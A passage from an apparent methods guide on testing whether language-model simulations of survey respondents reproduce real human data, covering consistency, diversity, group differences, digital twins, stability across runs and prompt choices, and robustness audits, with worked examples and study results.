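Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.81. If the average correlation is 0.8, alpha is 0.98. Psychologists designing a questionnaire usually welcome a higher alpha because it means less random error. But real people's answers are inconsistent, since they misread questions and may love their job and still dread Mondays. If a model bases every answer on a single judgment, such as "this employee is engaged", these inconsistencies disappear. A simulation's alpha should therefore match the human alpha, and a higher figure counts as an error.

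Because of this error, a short questionnaire could seem reliable in a simulated pilot but turn out to be too noisy with real people. Excess consistency also strengthens the correlations between questionnaires. If two traits have a true correlation of 0.5 and each questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, the scores will correlate at about 0.35. With a reliability of 0.98, they will correlate at 0.49.

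A model's answers can also be consistent across items because the model hardly distinguishes between topics. In human responses to a March 2026 US Census Bureau survey covering life satisfaction, mental health and trust in institutions, correlations were about 0.20 higher between items on the same topic than between items on different topics. For the four models that Chidichimo and colleagues could assess, the difference was between −0.09 and 0.07.

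Over-coherent answers can lead researchers to report effects that don't exist. In the Lithuanian data, attitudes to change have a real indirect effect on performance through engagement. Employees with better attitudes to change are more engaged, and more engaged employees rate their performance higher. The standardised coefficients are 0.42 and 0.39, and multiplying them gives an indirect effect of 0.16. As a control, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested seven indirect effects that were not significant in the human data. Four of them were significant in the synthetic answers. Some of these effects may be real but too small to detect with only 263 employees. Still, a researcher with only the synthetic answers would have reported all four as findings.

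### SSDataBench and the order of life events

Opinion surveys and personality questionnaires record people at one moment. Much social research concerns how lives develop over time, which a simulation can get wrong in additional ways. For example, it might reproduce the real distributions of age at marriage and age at first birth, yet be badly wrong about how many people have a child before marrying.

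In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (*PNAS*, May 2026), Xie, Liang and colleagues introduced SSDataBench, which tests this. They argue that synthetic data should meet the standard that justifies surveys, which is that a good sample reproduces the statistics of its population, even if no one can predict a particular member's answers. The benchmark tests five types of pattern, illustrated here with typical examples.

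| Type of pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Distribution of one variable | The share of adults who are married |
| Association between two variables | How income varies with education |
| Prediction of an outcome from several variables | How health varies with age, income and education together |
| Sequence of life events | The order and timing of finishing education, marrying and having children |
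| Association between sequences and other characteristics | Whether graduates' lives follow a different order from other people's |

*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* tested 15 language models against seven sources of real data on demographics, socioeconomic status, marriage, health, abilities and attitudes. Four of these sources follow the same people over time: the American National Longitudinal Survey of Youth and Add Health, the China Family Panel Studies, and Understanding Society in the United Kingdom. The other three are American and cover a single point in time: the census, the annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, and the General Social Survey.

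The models strongly tended to compress the variety of real lives into a few simple types. A simulation with this fault might have most graduates finish university, start a career, marry and have children, in that order. Each life would be plausible, and the most common sequence might even be correct, but the data would have too few people who returned to education at 35 or married after having children. A researcher studying the effects of unusual careers would have almost nobody to study. Compression also exaggerates associations, because if all graduates live alike, education predicts the course of people's lives too well.

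Xie and colleagues gave the models only sparse information about each person, so more detailed profiles might still produce more varied lives. They also report preliminary evidence that training a model on social science data makes its output more realistic at the population level. This is promising because it suggests that training can reduce the models' compression, but the gains need testing on held-out surveys.

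### Early and recent models

The first results were encouraging. Argyle and colleagues compared associations in GPT-3's simulated answers with those in a real election survey. They used Cramér's V, which measures the association between two categorical variables on a scale from 0 to 1. *Simulating Public Opinion* gives the average difference as only −0.026. However, positive and negative differences can cancel out in an average, and some of the variables were easy to infer from others. For example, a model given someone's party and ideology can easily reproduce the association between ideology and voting.

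In 2023 a group of American political scientists ran a harder test, published in 2024. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo answer as each of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies of 2016 and 2020, rating that person's feelings towards groups such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants from 0 to 100. Every average rating was within one standard deviation of the real one. The researchers then ran 22 regressions to see how the ratings varied with ten personal characteristics, including age, race, income and party.

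Of the coefficients from the synthetic data, 48% differed significantly from the real ones, and 32% of these, or about 15% of all the coefficients, also had the opposite sign. With a sample this large, the reversed signs are more serious than the number of significant differences. The model did best on ideology and exaggerated the influence of party, while its errors on other characteristics were much worse.

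Recent models seem to reproduce the direction of relationships more reliably. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that current models do so for the main relationships in their questionnaires, and Robinson found the order of correlations largely intact. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that models greatly understate how much life satisfaction varies but largely preserve how that variation differs between social groups. These studies use different surveys and analyses from the 2023 test, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from better models.

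Simulated data remain unreliable for estimating the size of relationships, which models sometimes understate and sometimes exaggerate. In one comparison by Chidichimo and colleagues, the correlation between people's numeracy and their choice in a classic gambling problem was 0.28 in the human data but 0.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol using demographic profiles. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys. Depending on the topic, the models either compressed or exaggerated differences between demographic groups, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Multiplying every association by the same factor would not correct errors like these, and any that remain would bias an analysis that used synthetic answers in place of real ones.

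Models also have trouble reproducing relationships that are missing from their prompts. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash summary statistics for patients with hip fractures and had them generate individual records. Gemini matched the average age (85.6) and the average score for independence in daily activities (15.9), but GPT's average independence score was only 4.9. None of the three reproduced the correlations and regression results, which the prompts had not included. The study therefore considers such records suitable only where low-fidelity data would be enough, such as for teaching or writing analysis code.

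## Testing diversity and differences between groups

A simulation can roughly reproduce the averages and associations in real data even when its simulated people are too similar to one another. It can also match the overall amount of variation but have too little within groups and too much between them.

Researchers often don't test whether simulated behaviour varies as much as real behaviour. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies published between 2023 and 2025. Fourteen compared average behaviour with real data, but only nine of those also compared how much behaviour varied. Most of the nine found less variation among simulated agents than among people. Wu and colleagues also stress that researchers need to test the agents' answers, because varied profiles do not guarantee varied behaviour. In an evacuation simulation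 they cite, agents with different personas followed surprisingly similar paths.

### Measures of diversity

The variance ratio is the variance of the synthetic answers divided by the variance of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means both are equally spread out. Some researchers report the ratio of standard deviations instead, which is the square root of the variance ratio. The tariff ratings described earlier had exactly matching averages but a variance ratio of 0.30.

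Entropy measures how evenly answers are distributed over the options:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of respondents choosing option i, and options that nobody chose count as zero. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and highest when every option is equally common. It ignores the order of the options, so it also suits questions with unordered options, such as which party someone supports.

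Option coverage is the share of answer options chosen by real people that synthetic respondents also choose. Suppose households rate their trust in the electricity supplier from 1 to 5, and three simulations produce different results.

| Ratings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Variance ratio | Entropy (bits) | Options used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real households | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 | 2.32 | 5 of 5 |
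| Simulation A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 2 of 5 |
| Simulation B | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0.25 | 1.50 | 3 of 5 |
| Simulation C | 5% | 5% | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.25 | 1.12 | 5 of 5 |

All three simulations have the right average. Simulation A has twice the real variance but only two kinds of answer. B and C have the same variance ratio, but B leaves out the extremes, while C includes every option and gives one of them far too often. The aim is to match the diversity of the human data, not maximise it, so if 95% of real households gave the same answer, high entropy in the simulated answers would be an error.

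Entropy and option coverage depend on sample size. If 1% of the population chooses an option, about 60% of random samples of 50 people will not include it. Researchers should therefore compare real and synthetic samples of the same size. Chance is less likely to explain why an option is missing or rare in synthetic data when many real people choose it. Verasight compared synthetic respondents with 2,000 American adults and found answer options chosen by more than 5% of the adults but fewer than 1% of the synthetic respondents.

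For free-text answers, researchers can use an embedding model, which converts each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. They then average the similarity of every pair of answers. If the average is higher for synthetic answers than for human ones, the synthetic answers are less diverse. Both style and opinion affect this measure, and language models tend to write neat sentences of similar length, while some people write "no idea" or complain about something else. So it helps to sort the answers into themes too, and check whether the simulated households raise the less common objections to the tariff.

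### Rare and impossible combinations

None of these measures can show whether a population includes unusual combinations of traits. A travel survey of a few thousand people might contain no 80-year-old students, although the city has some. Researchers call a combination that exists in the population but not in the sample a sampling zero. The survey also contains no eight-year-olds with driving licences, but this is a structural zero, because no such people exist. The sample alone can't show which kind of zero a missing combination is.

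Iterative proportional fitting never creates a combination of attributes that is missing from its seed, so if the seed survey has no elderly students, the generated population won't either. A neural network trained on the same survey learns how attributes go together and can produce new combinations, but some of them will be impossible. Precision and recall describe this trade-off. Precision is the share of generated combinations that exist in the population, and recall is the share of existing combinations that the generator produces.

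Suppose the population has 1,000 different combinations and the sample includes 700 of them.

| Generator | Combinations produced | Combinations that exist | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies records from the sample | 700 | 700 | 100% | 70% |
| Copies them and adds 300 new combinations | 1,000 | 850 | 85% | 85% |
| Produces every conceivable combination | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100% |

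The second generator produces half of the 300 combinations that the sample missed, but half of its new combinations are impossible. Its precision is higher, at 85%, because that figure also counts all the copied records.

Garrido, Borysov and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis*, used a Danish travel survey with more than 60 variables to test the trade-off between recovering real combinations missing from a sample and generating impossible ones. For each missing combination recovered, drawing each attribute independently produced over twenty times as many impossible combinations as their best neural network. Kim and Bansal (2023), in *A deep generative model for feasible and diverse population synthesis*, changed the training of two networks to discourage impossible combinations. One network recovered 23.5% of the population missing from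 the sample with a precision of 79.2%, and the other recovered 18.3% with a precision of 89.0%. The first would suit a planner who needs unusual households and can filter out impossible ones with simple rules, such as a minimum driving age.

To run such a test, researchers usually treat a large dataset as the population and train the generator on part of it. The test then counts real combinations too rare to appear in the large dataset as impossible, so the measured precision is somewhat too low.

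When researchers simulate people with a language model, they write the profiles and can include as many unusual people as they need. But the answers generated for these people may be those of the most typical members of their groups.

### Variation within and between groups

Suppose a population consists of two equal groups. In reality, 60% of group A and 40% of group B support a policy. In a simulation, the figures are 80% and 20%. To compare the two, we can divide the total variance into two parts:

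Total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

For a yes-or-no question, the variance within a group is the share who say yes multiplied by the share who say no.

| | Reality | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Support in group A | 60% | 80% |
| Support in group B | 40% | 20% |
| Total support | 50% | 50% |
| Average variance within groups | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Variance between groups | 0.01 | 0.09 |
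| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of variance between groups | 4% | 36% |

Total support and total variance match the real data exactly, so a test of the whole population would find no error. But the gap between the groups has tripled from 20 points to 60, and the share of variance between groups is nine times as large because it depends on the square of that gap.

In reality, two people from the same group agree about the policy 52% of the time and two people from different groups agree 48% of the time, so group membership makes little difference to whether people agree. In the simulation, the figures are 68% and 32%. A campaign that relied on the simulation would give up on most of group B, although 40% of the group actually supports the policy.

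A simulation can also make groups too similar, which is just as easy to miss. In the earlier simulation where half the renters and half the owners supported the tariff, none of the variance lay between the groups. Researchers should therefore report both the spread within each group and the gaps between groups. Small samples also exaggerate the variance between groups, because group averages differ by chance. With many groups of ten people each, these chance differences alone would account for about 10% of the total variance.

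### Group differences in simulated surveys

In a study published in September 2026, Pew Research Center tested digital twins against high-quality opinion polls. Smith (2026), in *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, reports that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly overall, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew is not a neutral party, because it surveys real people and considers this essential to measuring public opinion, but its findings agree with those of others. A Pew article from May 2026 described earlier research in which AI-generated estimates stereotyped groups, represented Republicans' views less well and understated disagreement.

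Errors can be larger still for people whose traits rarely go together. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared the answers of 18 language models with a large American election survey. The models were less accurate for less common groups such as Black Republicans. A model can predict most Black Americans' votes from their race and most Republicans' votes from their party, but for Black Republicans the two predictions conflict. This is a serious weakness because companies often promote synthetic respondents as a way to study hard-to-reach groups.

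Morris and colleagues report errors of about 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents and up to 30 points for small subgroups. Chance explains part of this. A percentage based on 50 real people has a standard error of up to 7 points, and the largest of many subgroup errors is usually partly due to chance. But an error of 30 points is more than four times that standard error.

Simulations often exaggerate differences between groups, but not always. The most elaborate simulation by Morris and colleagues pulled Democrats and Republicans towards an even split, and Ratto found errors in both directions.

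In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) studied four language models with 3,200 participants from 16 demographic groups and distinguished two errors. Misportrayal means that a model's answers as a member of a group resemble what outsiders think about the group more than what its members say themselves. This can happen because online text about a group does not always come from its members, and writers rarely state their identity. Flattening means that the answers vary too little within the group. A simulation could make one error without the other. For example, it could flatten blind people without misportraying them by always giving the answer most blind people would give.

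They add that a prompt such as "answer as a woman" implies that being a woman should determine the answer, even to questions where gender makes no difference. One way to test this is to change only the group named in the profile. If real men and women answer alike but the simulated answers change, the label has too much influence.

People's impressions of realism are a poor substitute for such tests. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), participants who judged the decisions of simulated people sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes while questioning unfamiliar ones. Tuning a simulation until it seems realistic to such judges could therefore make its stereotypes worse. The study gives the example of a simulated city where all conservative residents prefer paper application forms. This would be a stereotype even if real conservatives preferred paper slightly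 more often than other residents, and planners might reduce digital outreach to conservatives because of it.

### Distortions in digital twins

If a model stereotypes people because it is given only their demographics, giving it more information about each person should help. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested this with digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. The researchers put each person's answers in the prompt, then ran 19 new studies on topics such as privacy, hiring algorithms and luxury goods, in which a total of 1,784 people and their twins answered the same questions. They preregistered 164 outcomes. Many of the materials were new, which reduces the risk of leakage.

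| Information about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with the gap measured as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by 1 out of a possible 6, so it scores 0.833. This measure rewards a lack of diversity. If real answers were spread evenly over this scale, random answers would score about 0.62, while answering 4 for everyone would score about 0.71.

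The correlations are more informative, because they measure whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. Adding hundreds of earlier answers raised the average correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, which is a clear improvement but still a weak relationship. The model with no information about the participants still reached 0.080, presumably because participants in some studies saw different materials and the model responded to those.

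The twins' averages were typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human averages. Peng and colleagues point out that this is roughly the error to expect from asking just ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's, despite all the personal detail in their prompts. The researchers describe five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: twins of different people are too similar.
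- Stereotyping: a twin follows the tendencies of its demographic group more than those of its own person.
- Representation bias: twins represent some groups better than others.
- Ideological bias: the twins' answers have a political slant.
- Hyper-rationality: twins choose more rationally than people do.

Park and colleagues got better results from their own twins. The best twins answered about 12 percentage points more of the General Social Survey questions correctly than simulations given only demographics. The late 2026 revision of their study also measures eight distortions, each as the gap between the real participants and simulations based only on demographics. It tests how much the twins' additional information reduces each gap.

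| Distortion in the demographic simulations | Share of the gap closed by interviews and surveys |
|---|---|
| Averages too high or too low | 50% |
| Too little variation in answers | 57% |
| Wrong distribution of answers | 49% |
| Answers to different questions too closely related | 60% |
| Attitudes too easily summarised by one underlying score | 64% |
| Attitudes too closely tied to ideology | 60% |
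| Experimental effects too large | 46% |
| Choices in economic games too rational | No reliable reduction |

These percentages measure improvement, not how much error remains. If demographic simulations had a standard deviation 40% too small, closing 57% of the gap would still leave it about 17% too small. Park and colleagues preregistered their main accuracy tests but not the distortion measures.

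Part of the contrast between the two studies comes from how they measure success. Peng and colleagues note that Park and colleagues' much higher correlations compare answers across questions for each participant. A twin can score well on that measure by reproducing which statements most people agree or disagree with, even if it captures nothing specific to its own person. But this doesn't explain the 12-point gain in the share of correct answers. Survey questions on politics, religion and family are probably more closely related to the interviews and other survey answers in the prompts than the questions in Peng and colleagues' new studies were to their participants' earlier answers. That fits the earlier results on richer profiles.

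### Why simulated people are too similar

Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to training models to predict text, which they say rewards common expressions and suppresses unusual ones, so that a model behaves as an "average persona". In their example, GPT-4 played a game where everyone guesses a number and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The model reproduced the popular human guesses of 33, 50 and 66, but chose the numbers in between much less often than people did. A researcher could learn from the model's guesses which strategies are popular, but not how many people use each one.

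Training to predict text can't be the whole explanation, because a model that predicted text perfectly would give a rare opinion the same probability with which it occurs. Developers also train models further to produce answers that people prefer, which may remove unpopular or careless ones. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which such training moved models towards liberal views and polarised attitudes.

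The way researchers collect the answers can produce the same faults even if the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose the model assigns a 60% chance of supporting a policy to people in group A and a 40% chance to people in group B, but researchers always take the most likely answer for each person. Every simulated member of group A will then support the policy and every simulated member of group B will oppose it. This turns a 20-point difference between the groups into a 100-point difference and removes all disagreement within them. Taking the most likely answer could explain some of the exaggeration that Pew found.

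If a profile explains 10% of the variance in people's ratings, the best single guess for each person is the average rating from people with that profile. Those guesses have only 10% of the real variance. A model that predicts individuals as well as possible from a short profile will therefore produce a population with far too little variety.

### Remedies

One remedy is to ask the model for a distribution, either the percentage of a group that would give each answer or the probability of each answer for each person. In the example above, the model could then give 60% and 40%. This works only if the percentages are accurate, and they can also reflect stereotypes. The simulation that pulled both American parties towards an even split asked for probabilities, so this method can still get the difference between groups wrong.

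It also leaves open how to turn the percentages into individual people. If a researcher draws each answer separately, the population will have the right share of each answer but will lack any relationships between answers that the profiles don't explain. For example, someone who distrusts the supplier would be no more likely to reject its tariff than others with the same profile.

Richer profiles give a model a basis for answering differently for different people, but not every addition helps. When Park and colleagues gave the model a short description that each participant had written, accuracy was 59.7%, no better than with demographics. The additional information must be relevant to the question, and even then the answers may vary too little.

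Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a particular kind of data, had the best results in Park and colleagues' study. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. This raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% and closed a median of 69.3% of the gap across the eight distortions, compared with 53.5% for the larger model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on demographics instead gave only 62.2% accuracy, so most of the benefit depended on knowing more about each person. Neither approach made choices in the economic games less rational.

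This kind of fine-tuning needs real answers to the same questions, so it can help fill in missing answers but cannot replace the first survey.

The simplest way to increase variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among possible answers. If a model gives one answer a probability of 95% and another 5%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to about 81% and 19%. A higher temperature moves the answers to every question towards an even split, even where real people almost all agree. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that it reduced flattening but did not remove it.

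Randomness also adds variety that is unrelated to people's traits. Suppose half of a group of renters own an electric car, and in reality 90% of the car owners and 30% of the others support the overnight tariff, which is 60% overall. In the simulation, every renter supports it at first, so the researcher raises the temperature until only 60% do. Total support and variance are now correct, but support is about 60% among both car owners and the others, so the real difference of 60 points is missing. To detect this, the researcher would have to check how support varies with a trait such as car ownership, and compare the result with real data that was not used to choose the temperature.

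## Testing stability under repetition and small changes

A simulation that comes within 2 points of a real survey may have been lucky. The figure might change if the researcher ran the simulation again, listed the answer options in a different order, or switched to a newer version of the model. Stability therefore has three parts:

- Repeated runs: how far results change when the model, prompt and settings stay the same.
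- Incidental changes: how far results change when the researcher rewords a question, reverses the options, or presents the same profile as a list instead of a paragraph.
- Models and versions: how far results change when another model, or another release of the same one, gives the answers.

Psychologists call consistency across repetitions test-retest reliability, and consistency across equivalent wordings parallel-forms reliability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies both terms to language models. It warns that researchers still need to repeat their runs at a temperature of 0. A model should always choose its most likely answer at that setting, but small rounding differences in the computation and unannounced updates to the model can change the output.

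### Human variability as the standard

A simulation's answers should vary as much as people's do, so they can be too consistent as well as too inconsistent. The target is human repeat agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked again. Researchers also use this rate as a ceiling for accuracy.

Suppose the electricity supplier plans to survey the same households before and after an advertising campaign. If people repeat their answers 73% of the time, 27% of answers will change even if the campaign has no effect. If the supplier piloted the survey with synthetic respondents who repeat 99% of their answers, it would conclude that almost any change is due to the campaign.

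A simulation's results should not change with choices that real respondents never see, such as the temperature setting or whether a profile is written as bullet points, because that variation can't represent anything about people. Respondents do see the wording of a question and the order of its options, and both can affect their answers, so the simulation should show the same effects.

### Repetition, paraphrase and option order

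Chidichimo and colleagues compared people and models on several tests of this kind.

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a duplicate personality question | 73% | Qwen 54%, Gemma 99% |
| Same answer to a paraphrased question | 85% | Llama 4 Scout 90%, the other eight 100% |
| Belief falls at some point as scientific agreement rises | 48% | 0% for all nine |
| Change in the share choosing one answer when the options are reversed | −4.4 points | Mistral −10.6, GPT-5.6 Sol −0.3, Scout 0, Qwen +0.5 |

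The first row covers only three pairs of questions, but the models' errors are large and go in both directions. A model can also repeat its answers without being coherent. Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time, but it took the same side on opposite statements about 21% of the time, compared with 8% for people.

The paraphrase test used yes-or-no questions about values. The models received no profiles and answered all the questions on a topic in one request, so they could see the different wordings together. Perfect agreement is less surprising under these conditions, and they might be less consistent if they answered each wording separately as a particular person.

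In the third test, respondents said how likely a claim was to be true if 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99% of scientists agreed with it. Almost half lowered their estimate at least once as agreement rose. Some may have been careless and others suspicious of near-unanimity, but a simulation that left these people out would make a campaign about scientific consensus look more dependable than it is.

The option-order test used a question about attention to politics from the 2024 American National Election Studies. Reversing the options hardly changed the answers of three of the four models in the table, but it shifted Mistral's answers more than twice as much as people's. About 800 people saw each order, so the standard error of the human effect could be as high as 2.5 points, and the data can't distinguish Mistral from people very sharply.

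Raw agreement also depends on how evenly people divide between the options. If 90% of people say yes to a question, two unrelated sets of answers will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

An observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.17 on that question, but 0.70 on one where people split evenly.

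Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repeated their simulation 20 times using the profiles of about 30 employees. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between employees rather than between repeats. It ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4, and 22 of the 30 models were above the published human figure of 0.78. The correlation rises when repeats become more alike or when employees differ more from each other, so researchers should report both kinds of variation.

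### Profile format and other hidden choices

Repeating a run can make a simulation look more stable than it is, because all the researcher's choices stay the same. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repeated a simulation, the average answer to a question changed by only 0.05 scale points, but translating the questionnaire from Lithuanian into English changed it by 0.26.

In a similar example from *Stable Personas* (2026), models completed an ADHD symptom questionnaire while playing people with different levels of symptoms. Over repeated runs, Claude's scores for the moderate profile averaged 15.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.8, while GPT OSS averaged 22.1 for the same profile. Across the models, the average was 15.1 with one prompt format and 21.1 with another. The order of the profiles was more robust, since the highest model average for the moderate profile was below the lowest for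 the severe one.

Dividing a questionnaire across several requests can also change the answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared asking all 68 questions in one request with asking them in 12 requests, one for each subscale. For Llama 4 Maverick, the average shift between the two methods was 1.26 standard deviations of the individual changes. With 30 respondents, chance alone would produce a shift of about 0.15.

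Results can also depend on which answers go into the profile and which the model has to predict. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them complete another as that person. The correlation between two traits shouldn't depend on which questionnaire the model is given. But when Qwen3.8-27B predicted conscientiousness from empathy, the correlation was 0.63, and when it predicted empathy from conscientiousness, it was −0.41. Each figure comes from only 40 people, but sampling error alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. Across 27 pairs of questionnaires, the correlations in the two directions agreed fairly well for Gemma and Llama but hardly at all for Qwen.

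### New models and new versions

A newer model is not always a better simulator. Lee and Wang tested three successive releases of Llama with 70 billion parameters on 14 pairs of questionnaires. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each got the direction of the correlation right for 13 pairs, while the newest release, Llama 3.3, got only 10 right and had the largest average error. Fourteen pairs are too few to rank models reliably. Qwen, for instance, scored 71% on these pairs and 83% on the full set of 139. The result is still a good reason to test each release before using it.

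Model updates are a particular problem for tracking opinion. Suppose the supplier simulates support for its tariff every month, and support falls by 5 points just after the provider updates the model. As *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) points out, without regular human data the supplier can't tell whether opinion or the model has changed. The supplier could measure the update's effect by running the old and new versions on the same month's prompts, but only if the old version is still available.

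*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that providers of closed models often change the default version and withdraw old ones. Two versions of GPT-3.5 that researchers compared in an earlier study are no longer available. Researchers with enough computing power can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model, which stays the same until they replace it.

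### Analytic flexibility

Researchers who simulate people have to make many choices that nobody can fully justify, and different choices can lead to different conclusions, which is called analytic flexibility. To measure its effect, Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on belief in a just world and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated them in 252 ways, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and the number of questions in each request.

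The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among the real participants, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations. With GPT-3.5, full demographic information and one question per request, the correlation was 0.24 at a temperature of 1, but −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5. Randomness in the models' answers can't explain most of the spread, because the 31 usable simulations at a temperature of 0 covered the same range.

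The small human sample makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. When Cummins split the participants into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The typical simulation differed from a human half by 0.26. But the simulations that most often came closer to one human half than the other half did used little or no demographic information, so they can't have succeeded by simulating particular people. A researcher who runs only one simulation also doesn't know whether it is typical or extreme.

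Cummins then reanalysed Argyle and colleagues' comparison of associations in GPT-3's answers with those in a real election survey. In the original data, the human and simulated patterns of association had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins tried 66 alternative setups with 500 of the survey's participants, and the 53 that gave usable results produced correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher could therefore have reported the same method as a success or a failure.

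Copying the settings of a successful study does not solve this problem, because settings that work well for one analysis can do poorly in another. The best alternative in this reanalysis used GPT-3.5 with full profiles at a temperature of 1.5, but similar settings had done poorly on the correlation between the two questionnaires.

### A grid of arbitrary choices

Researchers can measure this flexibility instead of hoping that it is small:

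1. List every choice that could reasonably have been different, such as the model, profile format, wording and option order.
2. Decide which result matters and what would count as a different conclusion, before running anything.
3. Run every combination, or a random selection if there are too many.
4. Report the spread of the results and how often the conclusion changes.

Suppose the supplier will introduce its tariff if at least 45% of households support it. The supplier tests two models, two profile formats and two option orders, with 1,000 synthetic households in each of the eight combinations.

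| Profile format | Option order | Support, model A | Support, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | Original | 52% | 50% |
| Paragraph | Reversed | 49% | 48% |
| List | Original | 47% | 46% |
| List | Reversed | 43% | 41% |

If the supplier had run only the first combination with model A, it would have reported 52% with a margin of error of 3 points, comfortably above the threshold. The eight results in the whole grid range from 41% to 52%, and two of them would lead the supplier to abandon the tariff.

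Across the grid, support is 5.5 points higher on average with paragraphs than with lists, 3.5 points higher with the original option order, and 1.5 points higher with model A. Each difference has a standard error of about 1.1 points from sampling, so the difference between models could easily be due to chance. The effect of option order is not necessarily an error, because real households might react the same way, but this reasoning does not apply to the effect of profile format.

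The average of the eight results is 47%, close to the 46% in the real survey. Averaging removes only errors that differ between combinations, so it could just as well have given a figure far from the real one. It also matters what the researcher averages. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the answers that different models gave for each employee. The combined sample scored lower than any single model because averaging removed much of the variation between people.

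The number of runs needed to test every combination of choices grows quickly. Five choices with three options each make 243 combinations. Changing one choice at a time from a baseline would need only 11 runs, but would miss cases where the effect of one choice depends on another.

If real answers are available, Cummins recommends choosing the combination that best fits one part of the human data and testing it on the rest. In the study of 85 people, the best combination in the first half gave a correlation of 0.169, close to the human figure of 0.165. In the second half, the same combination gave −0.02, while the human figure was 0.357. With the 500 election-survey participants, the chosen combination's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The method seems to need a fairly large human sample, which may already be enough to answer the original question.

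### Robustness audits

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it. In one of their experiments, pairs of simulated players played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each player's profile described someone strategic who wanted the highest payoff. With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower when the profile was a descriptive list than when it was plain prose.

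The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Changing how the prompt presented the history of the game had much smaller effects, so a researcher who varied only that would also have missed the problem.

Ye and colleagues separate changes to the simulated situation, such as who can communicate with whom, from changes to how the prompt describes it. They recommend stating in advance which results would preserve a claim, then classifying the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. If the tariff were popular only in simulated towns with many electric cars, the claim would be limited in scope. If it were popular only when profiles were written as paragraphs, the claim would be sensitive to implementation and the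 supplier shouldn't rely on it.

The amount of auditing can depend on a study's purpose, which helps answer the objection that such audits cost too much. Ye and colleagues would require little of a study that only generates ideas, as long as the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, run or model. They would require more of a study that explains why something happens, and the most of one that guides policy. This is sensible, although researchers must still decide how many variations are enough.

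### Selective robustness

A model that gave the same answer to everything would pass any test of stability. Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026), in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, therefore propose "selective robustness". Results should stay the same when only the presentation changes, and should move in a direction specified in advance when the situation changes. Three simulations of support for the tariff show the difference:

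| Simulation | Large discount, two wordings | Small discount, two wordings | Effect of wording | Effect of discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
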